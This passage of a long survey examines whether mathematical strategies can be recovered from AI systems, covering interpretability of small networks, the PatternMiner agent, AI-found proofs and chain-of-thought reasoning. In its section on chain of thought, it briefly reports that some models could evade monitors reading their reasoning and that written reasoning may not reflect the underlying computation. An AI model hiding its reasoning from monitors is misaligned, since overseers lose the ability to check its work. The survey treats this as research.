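That list had already appeared in *Sweep maps* (Armstrong, Loehr and Warrington, 2014), which studied procedures that sort the steps of a path by level. One of them starts at the top level, works down to 0, and reads each level from right to left. On 110010 it reads position 2, then 5, 3 and 1, then 6 and 4, as in the table. *Sweep maps* also proved that this sweep gives the zeta map up to the same reversal. The theorem about the scaffolding map follows from this result and the observation that the markers reach every position at the right time.

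The new part is therefore the procedure. The sweep scans the whole word again for each level, while the markers spread out from the peaks and visit each position once. Huang and colleagues call their map "reminiscent of the sweep map" and say the main difference is its use of peaks. It seems fair to call this a new algorithm, but the novelty is modest. It would matter more if starting from the peaks helped settle an open question about related maps.

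The algorithm also differs from the network that inspired it. Half the symbols the algorithm reads are 1s, which the network's decoder almost entirely ignores. The network might infer the positions of the 1s from those of the 0s, but the algorithm has no such step. Alternatively, the encoder might copy information about the 1s into its activations at the 0s. *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* rejects this explanation based on the ablation and the probe, but neither tests it. The ablation blocks the decoder's access to the 1s only after the encoder could already have mixed information from different positions.

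The probe's 84% accuracy is also hard to interpret. If the network relies on levels and almost never makes a mistake, a good probe should recover them more often than that, unless the network stores them in a form that a linear probe can't fully decode. The result also lacks a baseline from an untrained network, like the one McGrath and colleagues used for chess. Part of the 84% could come from position alone, since the level is always odd at odd positions and even at even ones.

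Huang, Jackson and Lee accept that the network seems to carry out a "fuzzy" version of their algorithm. They also found that retraining the same small design could produce a different internal solution. This weakens the idea that they read the algorithm off the network, though it doesn't weaken the theorem. They got the ideas of levels and of movement along runs of 0s from the network, and built an exact procedure from those hints. TrueDegree came from its agent in much the same way.

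### Giving the work to an AI agent

Inspecting a network by hand takes a lot of work, and Huang, Jackson and Lee suggest that AI agents could do more of it. *PatternMiner* describes a system in which a language-model agent does the whole job. A person gives the agent a broad goal, such as finding out when certain numbers are zero. The agent chooses a related prediction task, generates examples with mathematical software and trains a small model on them. The model might be a single yes-or-no test, a set of decision trees or a small transformer.

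The agent then interprets the model. For decision trees, it looks at which features matter and where the trees split. For neural networks, it compares inputs that cause similar activations, trains probes and tries activation patching. It states a conjecture based on what it finds, compares it with the literature and searches for counterexamples. It uses any counterexamples in the next round of training or to improve the conjecture. The agent can attempt a proof at any point, and a hostile review follows every attempt.

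Agents can also make conjectures without training any small models. In *MECA* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one group of agents develops a conjecture along with partial arguments for or against it, and another group checks those arguments. PatternMiner's conjectures, by contrast, start from patterns in examples, so the arguments have to be found later.

One of PatternMiner's studies shows the cycle clearly. A Kronecker coefficient is a whole number that depends on three partitions of n, which are ways of writing n as a sum. The agent trained decision trees to predict when the coefficient is zero, and they relied mostly on the largest part of each partition. This led the agent to a condition that Murnaghan had already found. If the largest parts are λ₁, μ₁ and ν₁, the coefficient can be positive only if

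n − λ₁ ≤ (n − μ₁) + (n − ν₁),

and likewise with the three partitions in any other order.

The agent then tried the same inequality with the two largest parts removed from each partition. For the partitions 1 + 1 + 1, 2 + 1 and 2 + 1, this leaves 1, 0 and 0, which break the inequality because 1 is more than 0 + 0. But the coefficient is 1, so the new condition is false.

### What the agent proved

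PatternMiner's developers applied it to five problems from Richard Stanley's 2000 survey. The problems concern numbers that are known or expected to be nonnegative. In four, the task is to find a collection of objects that the numbers count, and in the fifth, it is to determine whether certain coefficients are ever negative. The agent didn't fully solve any of the five, but it proved new theorems related to four.

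| Subject | New result | Contribution of the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Schubert structure constants | Zeros that partial tests miss; an inequality that settles two recent conjectures | Helped to find difficult examples for the first; direct computation suggested the second |
| Kronecker coefficients | No new theorem, only a statistical pattern | Led to bounds that people already knew |
| Row sums of character tables | A formula and a fast algorithm for one family | A learned matching rule failed |
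| Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials | Limits on a possible failure of invariance at length 13, since superseded | Two learned thresholds failed |
| Monomial immanants | Positivity for a larger family of coefficients | A classifier studied a separate question |

A Schubert structure constant counts the solutions of a geometric problem. For example, the problem might be to find a point in the plane and a line through it. If the point must lie on two given lines and the line must pass through another given point, there is exactly one solution, so the constant is 1. If the point must lie on three given lines in general position, there is no solution, so the constant is 0.

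The second case is easy to detect from the point alone, because the conditions on the point already contradict one another. In higher dimensions, the objects are chains of subspaces, each inside the next, and one can test for zeros by keeping only the subspaces of certain dimensions. The agent proved that no fixed number of dimensions is always enough. For every n ≥ 5, there is a problem in n-dimensional space with n − 3 relevant dimensions that has no solution, but has one if any of those dimensions is ignored. When n = 5, the relevant dimensions are 2 and 4. Some 2-dimensional subspace and some 4-dimensional subspace each meet all their own conditions, but no such pair has the first inside the second.

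From n = 6 on, a simple rule turns each example into the next. An example consists of three permutations, such as 215346, 135264 and 256134. The rule adds 1 to every number in the first permutation and puts a 1 in front. In the second and third, it adds 1 to every number that is at least 2 and puts a 2 in front. This gives 1326457, 2146375 and 2367145. At the next step, the first two permutations exchange roles, because the rule depends on which of them starts with 1. A reader can use this construction and follow its proof without a network.

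The row-sum result is an algorithm in the ordinary sense. The character table of the group of permutations of n objects is a grid of whole numbers, and the entries in a row can be negative even though their sum never is. For n = 100, adding up a row directly means summing about 190 million entries. The agent found a formula for rows labelled by partitions with all but k of their n units in the largest part. If k stays fixed, the work grows only like a power of n. The proof uses a known formula for the entries. The model the agent trained for this problem was meant to pair each negative term with a positive one that cancels it. On unseen cases, it assigned the same partner more than once, producing five excess collisions compared with a median of four for random scoring rules.

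### Inside a network that chooses swaps

The network the researchers examined most closely also most resembles a search policy. It receives three permutations, u, v and w, and chooses two consecutive values to swap in v so that the resulting Schubert constant is positive. The researchers tested it on 249 pairs of problems with the same u and v but different w, where no answer is right for both problems. The network got both problems right in 248 pairs.

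Activation patching picked out four of the network's 96 attention heads. Exchanging their outputs between the two problems in a pair changed the network's preference by an average of 15.7 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 4.1 for similar random sets of heads. But these four heads are only part of the mechanism. The network still got both problems right in 215 pairs with all four switched off, and in 80 pairs with only those four left on.

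Patching also showed which parts of the input mattered. One might expect the network to look mainly at the values it could swap, but it relied partly on where the other values were. The agent proved that any successful method must use some such information. In the simplest example, the network can swap 4 with 5 or 5 with 6 in

v = 1 6 2 3 7 5 8 4 9 10,

with u = 1 3 8 2 6 4 7 5 9 10. The two choices for w are

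1 10 5 2 6 4 8 3 7 9 and 2 10 5 1 6 4 7 3 8 9.

Only swapping 5 with 6 works for the first w, and only swapping 4 with 5 works for the second. The values 4, 5 and 6 are in the same places in both. The only differences are that 1 and 2 have changed places, and so have 7 and 8. A rule that looks only at the values it might swap must therefore give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong for at least one of them.

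The network gets both cases right. When the researchers copied its activations for the other values from the first case into the second, it gave the first case's answer. Copying in the opposite direction did not change the answer. The theorem explains why the network needs this information, and patching gives some evidence that the network uses it. How it turns those positions into a choice is still unknown.

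### Does looking inside help?

The experiment with two rule-writing agents, mentioned earlier, used this network. Each agent was a single session of the language model GPT-6.1 Sol, and both had the same tools, an hour to work, and the network's outputs for the same 320 pairs. Only one agent saw the results of the attention-head interventions. The researchers then tested both rules on the 249 pairs described above, which neither agent had seen.

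| Result | Predictions only | With attention-head interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Both problems right | 174 of 249 pairs | 214 of 249 pairs |
| Individual problems right | 423 of 498 | 457 of 498 |
| Both right, with equal weight for each family of pairs | 70.8% | 80.3% |

The last row matters because the 249 pairs come from only 22 families, each built from essentially the same u and v. The advantage is 16 percentage points when every pair counts equally but 9.5 when every family does, so some of the 16-point advantage comes from doing well on a few large families.

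Both rules solved the same 168 pairs. The rule written with the interventions solved another 46, and the other rule solved another 6. This is strong evidence that the rule written with the interventions is better on these problems, but much weaker evidence that the interventions made it better. Two sessions with identical information might also have produced rules of different quality, and nobody measured how much quality varies between such sessions.

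The content of the rules raises the same doubt. Both use a known set of inequalities for Schubert constants. The better rule adds a known technique called descent cycling and chooses among the remaining swaps by counting how many inequalities hold with equality. It isn't obvious how evidence about attention heads would suggest either addition. The interventions may have helped the agent indirectly, or it may have thought of a better idea without them. Repeating each condition twenty times would help separate these explanations. Giving some agents made-up intervention results would show whether accurate ones are necessary.

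### Where the trained models mattered less

Other checks are less favourable to interpretation. One used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. People use these networks because the features often seem to have recognisable meanings. The researchers scored each feature on how well it separated zero constants from positive ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the 1,024 features scored 0.9854, about the same as the best of 1,024 random combinations of the same activations, which scored 0.9855.

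Information about zeros was so easy to find in the network's activations that a high score was no reason to think a feature was special. An agent that tried to name the best feature could have been explaining an arbitrary direction. The network may still have learned something, since the random combinations also came from its activations.

The network also may not have been needed for some of the rediscoveries. Transformers trained on Schubert constants had led the agent to the classical condition that if the constant is positive, every descent of w is a descent of u or v. A descent is a place where a permutation's next value is smaller. In a later comparison, a search over 37 hand-picked features found this condition and two others without using a model's predictions. But that search had an unfair advantage because the features came from the earlier investigation.

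Some of the models had also failed to learn basic facts. Exchanging u and v never changes a Schubert constant, but one classifier's output depended on their order. The small networks in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* had the same weakness to a lesser degree.

The proof about monomial immanants shows how this system can produce a theorem without interpretation. An immanant is like a determinant with different weights on its terms. People already knew that certain coefficients were never negative when the partition was a hook, meaning that every part after the first is 1. The agent tried to extend this to a slightly larger class by showing that the extra terms were never negative on their own. A computed example refuted that, but it also suggested that the hook terms always offset the negative ones. The agent's attempt thus led to a proof, involving no trained model, that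 covers all partitions in which every part after the first is at most 2.

The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 read the records of all five studies and tally how the agent had arrived at its conjectures. Only about a sixth of the cases came from following up a feature that a model relied on. The most common method was changing the question, with 17 cases.

There is better evidence that small models help as search tools. Two agents looked for Schubert zeros that are hard to detect, with the same data and the same limits on time and queries to the mathematical software. The researchers told only one agent to train and use a small model. Both agents found equally difficult examples, but the one with the model needed far fewer queries: 78 instead of 438 for permutations of seven numbers, 784 instead of 7,112 for eight, and 2,953 instead of 18,591 for nine. Again, the researchers ran one session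 per condition, and they chose this measure after seeing some early progress. The result also concerns using a model's predictions to decide where to look, which doesn't require understanding them.

Having a larger number of difficult examples doesn't always lead to a better rule either. In another comparison, ordinary sampling found 6 difficult zeros in 2,048 calculations, and a more targeted method found 432. The rules that two agents wrote using these data differed on only one of 190 unseen zeros.

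The theorem about partial tests also needed human input. The agent kept finding zeros that took more dimensions to detect (five, then six, then seven) and seemed likely to continue indefinitely. The agent hadn't decided for itself what would make a worthwhile theorem. The researchers made that decision when they told it to look for a construction that would work for every n.

A comparison with language models working alone doesn't settle how much PatternMiner adds. Two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, each spent about 15 minutes on each of the five problems without training any predictors. They tended to produce formulas for special cases, while PatternMiner tended to find more general statements. Reviewers, who were also AI agents, accepted the arguments for 53 of the 66 claims. But PatternMiner had a much larger budget, access to the literature and some human guidance, any of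 which could explain why its statements tended to be more general.

### Can agents explain networks reliably?

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examines how to judge whether an agent's explanation of a network is right, using six published studies of language models. In each study, people had already identified the components that carry out a simple task, such as completing an acronym, and described what each group of components does. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 received the list of components and had to work out their roles through its own experiments, including activation patching.

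The agent chose its own experiments, averaging 14 for each component, and its explanations agreed fairly well with the published ones. The same language model did about as well when it received a fixed set of results and answered in one go, and letting the agent choose its experiments brought no consistent benefit.

Agreement with a published answer was also a poor measure. Haklay and colleagues found signs that the model remembered at least one of the studies, and that it could guess some other answers from superficial clues. The published descriptions weren't always right either. Researchers had labelled one attention head as attending to the previous word or word fragment, but in 150 samples of ordinary text it attended most strongly there only 42% of the time. An agent that disagreed with the label would have lost marks for a reasonable observation.

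An alternative is to test whether components with similar descriptions can replace one another inside the network. This test doesn't require a human answer for comparison, but it was proposed as only a first step.

Mathematics makes explanations easier to score. In PatternMiner's experiment with two agents, software could check every swap, so the score didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation. But the score measured how well each rule solved Schubert problems, and a rule can solve them well without describing how the network does. Testing whether a rule describes the network would require comparing the rule's choices with the network's, especially on problems where several swaps are correct or where the network makes a mistake.

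## Can a language model's strategy be recovered from what it writes?

A network that chooses swaps in a permutation produces no explanation of its choices, so researchers have to examine its activations. Much of the new AI mathematics of 2026 came from general language models, which write in words. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports such advances from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Researchers might hope to learn how these models search just by reading what they write.

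Language models write proofs, which show that a statement is true, and chains of thought, which are the text a model produces on the way to an answer, including ideas it drops. An internal computation selects each word in both, and nobody can read that computation directly.

### The unit distance proof

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. The best arrangements known were rescaled square grids, which give about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics, had disproved the conjecture.

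The grid works because of how whole numbers factor. If the grid point (a, b) stands for the complex number a + bi, then 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13 and 17 factor similarly, so 8 grid points lie at distance √5 from the origin, 16 at distance √(5 · 13) and 32 at distance √(5 · 13 · 17). Dividing all coordinates by √(5 · 13 · 17) gives every point far enough from the edge 32 neighbours at distance 1. Each new prime that factors this way doubles the number of neighbours, but the primes get bigger, so the grid has to grow too.

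The new construction keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that needs only one prime, such as 101. In a suitable number system of dimension 2f, 101 splits into f pairs of factors. With k + 1 options for each pair, there are (k + 1)^f combinations. Not every combination gives a usable number, but at least (k + 1)^f / r^(2f) of them do, where r measures how thinly the system's whole numbers are spread. Number theorists already knew of infinite towers of such systems in which r stays bounded while f grows, so one can choose k large enough that k + 1 exceeds r^2 throughout a tower.

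Each number in the system has f complex coordinates. The construction takes the numbers whose coordinates all lie in a fixed disc and plots one coordinate of each as a point in the plane. This gives at most A^f points and at least (AB)^f / 2 pairs at distance 1, where A and B don't depend on f and B is greater than 1. The number of pairs therefore grows at least as fast as n^(1 + log B / log A), where n is the number of points, and this exponent stays fixed above 1 as f increases.

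The model's own proof was more complicated. It used many primes, each to the first power, and had to balance their number against the size of r. After reading it, Will Sawin noticed that high powers of a single prime are enough. The explicit version by Alon and colleagues has an exponent of only 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸, but a separate refinement by Sawin reaches 1.014.

The proof is a poor record of where the idea came from. People had already used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition, and the paper left out closely related earlier work. Melanie Matchett Wood notes that when a person omits such references, mathematicians assume the person didn't know the work. They can't assume this about a language model, which is in some sense familiar with all of it.

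### What the chain of thought adds

The model's reasoning, which OpenAI released in abridged form, shows more of the search. According to Arul Shankar, the model spends most of it trying to build a counterexample rather than prove the conjecture. It runs quickly through ideas from many areas until a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that", then develops the construction methodically.

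Experts had a good reason not to try a sequence of ever larger number systems. Sawin explains that picking one larger system and then letting the set of points grow, as Erdős did with the grid, gives essentially Erdős's bound again. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using systems of bounded dimension. He thought of letting the dimension increase, but calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

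Shankar suggests that the model kept going because of some combination of good intuition, willingness to try long shots and a predisposition to attempt constructions. A mathematician would learn something different from each, but the text doesn't show how much each contributed. Even a minor choice is hard to explain. The model built its tower from extensions of degree 3, although degree 2 is slightly simpler. One line of the reasoning mentions possible "nuisances" with degree 2, but Alon and colleagues describe the reason as unclear.

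Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints that would let experts reconstruct it. Here the list might begin with "look for a counterexample" and then suggest generalising the grid to other number systems. Sawin contributes the idea of trying number systems of increasing dimension while keeping the prime factors small. This is a human-level heuristic that people can try on other problems, but it describes what an expert would have needed, which may not be what the model did. Gowers allows that a lot of "actual thought" could lie behind each step of the written reasoning.

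### Does the text match the computation?

Gowers's caution makes sense given how developers train these models. Training rewards a good final answer and shapes the reasoning mostly through its effect on that answer. The written reasoning has to help the model, but it doesn't have to describe the computation accurately or completely. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a model's chain-of-thought reasoning contribute to its answers on competition mathematics. They note that it is still largely unclear why such reasoning succeeds.

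Newer designs may also put less of the reasoning into words. Fortune (2026) reports that part of OpenAI's Astra model runs the same layers repeatedly, a design called "recurrent depth", so some reasoning steps never appear as text. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, though largely in tests that instructed them to. In mathematics, a model has no obvious reason to hide how it found a proof, so evasion is less of a worry than missing steps, which could include the key idea.

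One could test the text directly by deleting or changing a step and seeing whether the model still finds the proof. Outsiders couldn't do this for the unit distance problem, because OpenAI hadn't released the model.

### Walkthroughs written afterwards

In August 2026 OpenAI published results on ten more open problems, found by an internal version of Astra. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that each result comes with a Lean proof and "a model's narration of its thinking process". Willison (2026) describes this narration as a reconstruction that a model wrote from unpublished reasoning traces. Readers therefore have an account written after the answer was known, and they cannot check it against the original traces.

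Henry Yuen was well placed to judge one of these accounts, because Astra's proof builds on his 2016 paper. The proof concerns games in which two players share a quantum state and answer a referee's questions without communicating. If the players can't win a single game with certainty, their chance of winning many games at once should fall exponentially with the number of games. Yuen's paper proved a weaker, polynomial decline.

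In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) calls the walkthrough "interesting but opaque". The walkthrough states the problem, goes straight to the right construction, and then shows that it works with some unusual calculations. Yuen thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon. But he couldn't work out from the walkthrough or the Lean proof why anyone would have tried this approach, which is the main thing an account of a strategy should explain.

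He made a related complaint that the manuscript explains routine preparations at length but introduces its crucial step without comment. Elliot Glazer agrees that Astra is bad at identifying which parts of a proof are hard, thezvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If Glazer is right, model-written walkthroughs will tend to give the least explanation where readers most need help.

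The same article reports an informal experiment that shows how little can be inferred from a theorem about how it was found. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the ten problems to Claude Fable with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day. He thought the two models had found basically the same argument for only one of the five, Ehrhart's volume conjecture.

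### A reason for a formula

Alpöge had announced a different kind of result in July, a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the formula. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere. The counterexample sends (x, y, z) to the triple

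- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The map sends (1, −1, 5), (0, 2, −16) and (−1, 2, 8) all to (0, 2, 0), so the result doesn't determine the starting point. But its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, and because this is nonzero, the map can be undone locally around every point.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is easy to check, but it is surprising because as many as 1,299 coefficients have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, and three general polynomials of this degree have only 360 coefficients in total. A day after the announcement, Terence Tao rebuilt the example from simpler ideas in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new.

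He starts with multiplication. Take a linear expression L = as + bt and a quadratic one, Q = cs² + dst + et², and multiply them to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, any of which could have been L. For example, s²t + st² is

- s times (st + t²),
- t times (s² + st),
- −(s + t) times −st.

These are the three points above, in the same order, after a change of coordinates. Multiplication therefore can't be undone everywhere, but it can be undone locally if L and Q share no root, because a small change in the cubic moves its roots only slightly and one can still tell which root belongs to L.

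Tao guarantees this by requiring a²e − abd + b²c = 1, which also determines how constant factors are split between L and Q. He then keeps only the cubics in which s²t has coefficient 1, so that ad + bc = 1. These two equations in five unknowns define a three-dimensional set.

The conjecture is about ordinary three-dimensional space, though, and a set defined by two such equations isn't normally equivalent to it, but this one is. If a isn't 0, the equations determine d and e from a, b and c. If a = 0, they become b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b = c = 1 and leave d and e free. Tao shows that the two cases fit together smoothly and finds polynomial coordinates for the whole set. In those coordinates, multiplying L by Q is essentially the announced formula.

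There are three essentially different ways to make the final cut to three dimensions, and only this one works. Tao says he doesn't have a completely satisfactory geometric explanation for that, but he still explains much more than Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen do. Their paper, *Jacobian Conjecture*, explains which monomials appear in the formula but leaves their coefficients as an open problem.

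Tao's account explains why the formula works. It doesn't establish that Fable thought of multiplying polynomials, and it would be just as good an explanation if Fable had found the formula some other way.

### Seventeen million lines

A language model's output is much harder to read when it is very long. In November 2026 Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how the primes are distributed. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the Lean proof has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. The Lean community checked it in a day, but reading it at one line per second would take more than six months without a break.

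Alpöge also posted a four-page note, which Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) quotes at length. He says he steered the work towards the right setting and Claude supplied the surprising step. Mathematicians already had a proof of a similar statement for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That proof depends on a kind of multiplicity that is hard to find among the whole numbers. Claude's idea was to replace it with a long chain of operations called theta lifts.

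This is the beginning of an explanation, but Alpöge doesn't yet understand every argument in the proof. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he also says some of his descriptions may need correcting. He says Claude compiled the note's timeline of the discovery, which runs from October 6 to November 16, so the timeline has some of the same weaknesses as OpenAI's walkthroughs.

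The proof's length alone doesn't rule out a short explanation. Anthropic reports that in August Claude wrote a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that was 13 million lines long, although people had understood a proof of that theorem for decades. Much of the code in such a project sets out background and small steps that a specialist would skip. But people already knew the main ideas for Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas they have to find the ones for the Riemann hypothesis in the code.

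Translating the code into prose is only part of that job. *AIProver* (2026) notes that language models are much better at turning formal mathematics into prose than at the reverse, because a formal proof states every assumption. When the translations fail, it is mostly because they omit something or change the meaning. Even a perfect translation of 17 million lines would be too long to read, so someone has to decide what to leave out.

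The computer check doesn't cover those decisions. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) distinguishes whether a formal proof is correct from whether it reaches its conclusion the same way a prose argument does. A Lean proof uses tactics to transform goals, while prose moves from sentence to sentence and skips what seems obvious. The field has no precise, checkable definition of when the two match. A short account of the Riemann proof could therefore be wrong or describe a different argument, even though the theorem is true.

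An earlier result about the same function shows that a large search can end in a short proof. In August 2026 a research version of Claude raised the proportion of the function's zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. It produced 31 million tokens (words or parts of words) and went through 650 unsuccessful ideas before it brought in about 60 subagents, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic says two mathematicians then restated the proof in a concise note for experts. Experts can follow the proof without the 650 failed ideas, but someone studying Claude's strategy would want them because they show what it tried first and when it gave up.

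### New mathematics from the output

The unit distance proof has already led to further results. OpenAI lists five papers that followed it, including one by Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov that disproves the sum-product conjecture for real numbers. Under that conjecture, every finite set of numbers has either nearly as many different sums or nearly as many different products as its size allows. Another of the five, by Pohoata, applies split primes to a different problem about polynomials.

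Understanding the construction also shows where it is likely to fail. Sawin considered using growing number systems for a related question, how few different distances n points can have. Each prime factor at least doubles the number of choices in the unit distance problem, but here a prime factor of size P improves the count only by a factor of 1 + 1/P, which is too little to offset the loss from using a larger number system.

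Mathematicians could do all this from the construction alone, without needing to know why the model had tried growing number systems when experts had good reason not to. The model's published reasoning doesn't settle that question.

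## How can an explanation of a heuristic be checked?

A proof that the unit distance construction is correct can't confirm an account of how the model found it. People make several kinds of claim about heuristics, and each kind needs its own test. To test a claim about what the network computes, researchers change part of the network and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. A claim that a mathematical statement is true needs a proof. A claim that a rule works because of a certain property is about a population of problems, so it needs either tests on new populations, especially ones where the property is weaker, or a theorem about the rule's average performance.

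Small networks that add or multiply are good practice for telling these claims apart, because people already know the mathematics. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes the distinction for networks that combine elements of a group. The algorithm's correctness is a theorem, while its use by trained networks is an empirical finding.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The network saw 30% of the possible pairs during training. It memorised those first, and learned to add the other pairs only after about 10,000 passes through the training set. Nanda and colleagues then worked out from its weights and activations how it did the addition.

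The method is easiest to follow modulo 7, where 3 + 6 = 2. Place the numbers 0 to 6 evenly around a circle, so that a sits at the angle wa, with w = 2π/7. The network stores each number as the cosine and sine of its angle. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, which the usual identities do:

cos(wa + wb) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb,

sin(wa + wb) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.

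For 3 and 6 the cosines are −0.90 and 0.62, and the sines are 0.43 and −0.78. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97, which is the position of 2. The network then scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all the others. It repeats this at other frequencies, with 2w or 3w in place of w, and adds the scores.

| Candidate answer to 3 + 6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
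|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with w | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score with 2w | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

The second frequency increases the right answer's lead from 0.38 to 1.60. Extra frequencies matter even more modulo 113, where the trained network used five, because a single frequency gives the nearest wrong answer a score of 0.998.

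The identities prove that this method adds correctly. To show that the network uses it, Nanda and colleagues replaced the outputs of 433 of the 512 hidden units with short formulas in sines and cosines, and the accuracy didn't change. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores significantly increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Keeping only those frequencies reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was mostly noise. When they deleted the ten directions in the activations that carry the five cosines and five sines, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

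### A second way to add

This is strong evidence about one network, but other networks can add differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, which lets a network multiply internal values. In the other, they held the attention weights constant. Both networks placed the numbers on circles. The network with ordinary attention used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

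The Pizza starts from the midpoint between the two numbers' positions, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) · ( cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2) ).

The line from the centre through this point has half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double an angle. It can do this approximately without multiplying, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and absolute values are easy for the network's ordinary layers. The final score for c is

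|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between a and b. Modulo 7, both 1 + 1 and 3 + 6 equal 2, and the Clock gives them identical scores. With the Pizza, the factor is 1 for 1 + 1 and 0.22 for 3 + 6, so the correct answer's lead over the next-best answer falls from 0.38 to 0.08. This happens because 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is close to the centre and its direction is hard to determine.

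Because of this factor, the two explanations make different predictions. In the network with constant attention, the right answer's score depended clearly on a − b, as the Pizza predicts. When Zhong and colleagues then isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. Someone who had tried only the Clock formula might well have accepted 75% as a decent fit.

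Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained placed the numbers on clean circles. But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks approximate the same geometric map, which takes two points on a circle to a third. Whether they count as one algorithm or two depends on how much detail the explanation is meant to capture.

### Representations or cosets?

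The integers modulo n form a group under addition. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where the product xy means doing y first and then x. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to every element so that the matrix for xy is the matrix for x times the matrix for y. A representation is irreducible if it doesn't split into smaller ones.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks combine a and b by multiplying their matrices, ρ(a) and ρ(b), and then score each candidate c by

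the trace of ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹).

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, and it is largest when the product is the identity matrix, which happens when c = ab. For addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle wa, so the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)) and the Clock is a special case. In a network trained on S₅, the patterns that two representations predict accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Keeping only those patterns reduced the loss by 70%.

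Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same design in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that almost every neuron's input depended only on which coset of some subgroup each permutation belonged to. A subgroup is a smaller group inside the full group, and a coset is a shifted copy of it, such as the set of all permutations that send 1 to 5.

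For example, a neuron can test whether xy sends 1 to 5, which happens exactly when y sends 1 to the same object that x sends to 5. If objects 1 to 5 have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the neuron can take the value of the object that x sends to 5 and subtract the value of the object that y sends 1 to. If y sends 1 to 2 and x sends 2 to 5, the result is 2 − 2 = 0. If x sends 1 to 5 instead, the result is 4 − 2 = 2, and the neuron's activity counts against all permutations that send 1 to 5. These neurons output 0 in place of any negative number, so other neurons with the signs reversed are needed to detect the remaining mismatches. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of starting and ending objects, are enough to identify the permutation without multiplying matrices.

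Stander and colleagues ran interventions on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, but reversing both signs left it at 100%. They also let neurons output the absolute value of their input, so that one neuron could detect mismatches in both directions. Accuracy stayed perfect and the loss fell. The coset account predicts this improvement, and they argued that the representation account doesn't. They also noted that most of the evidence for the representation account fitted the coset account too, because a function that depends only on cosets tends to concentrate on a few representations.

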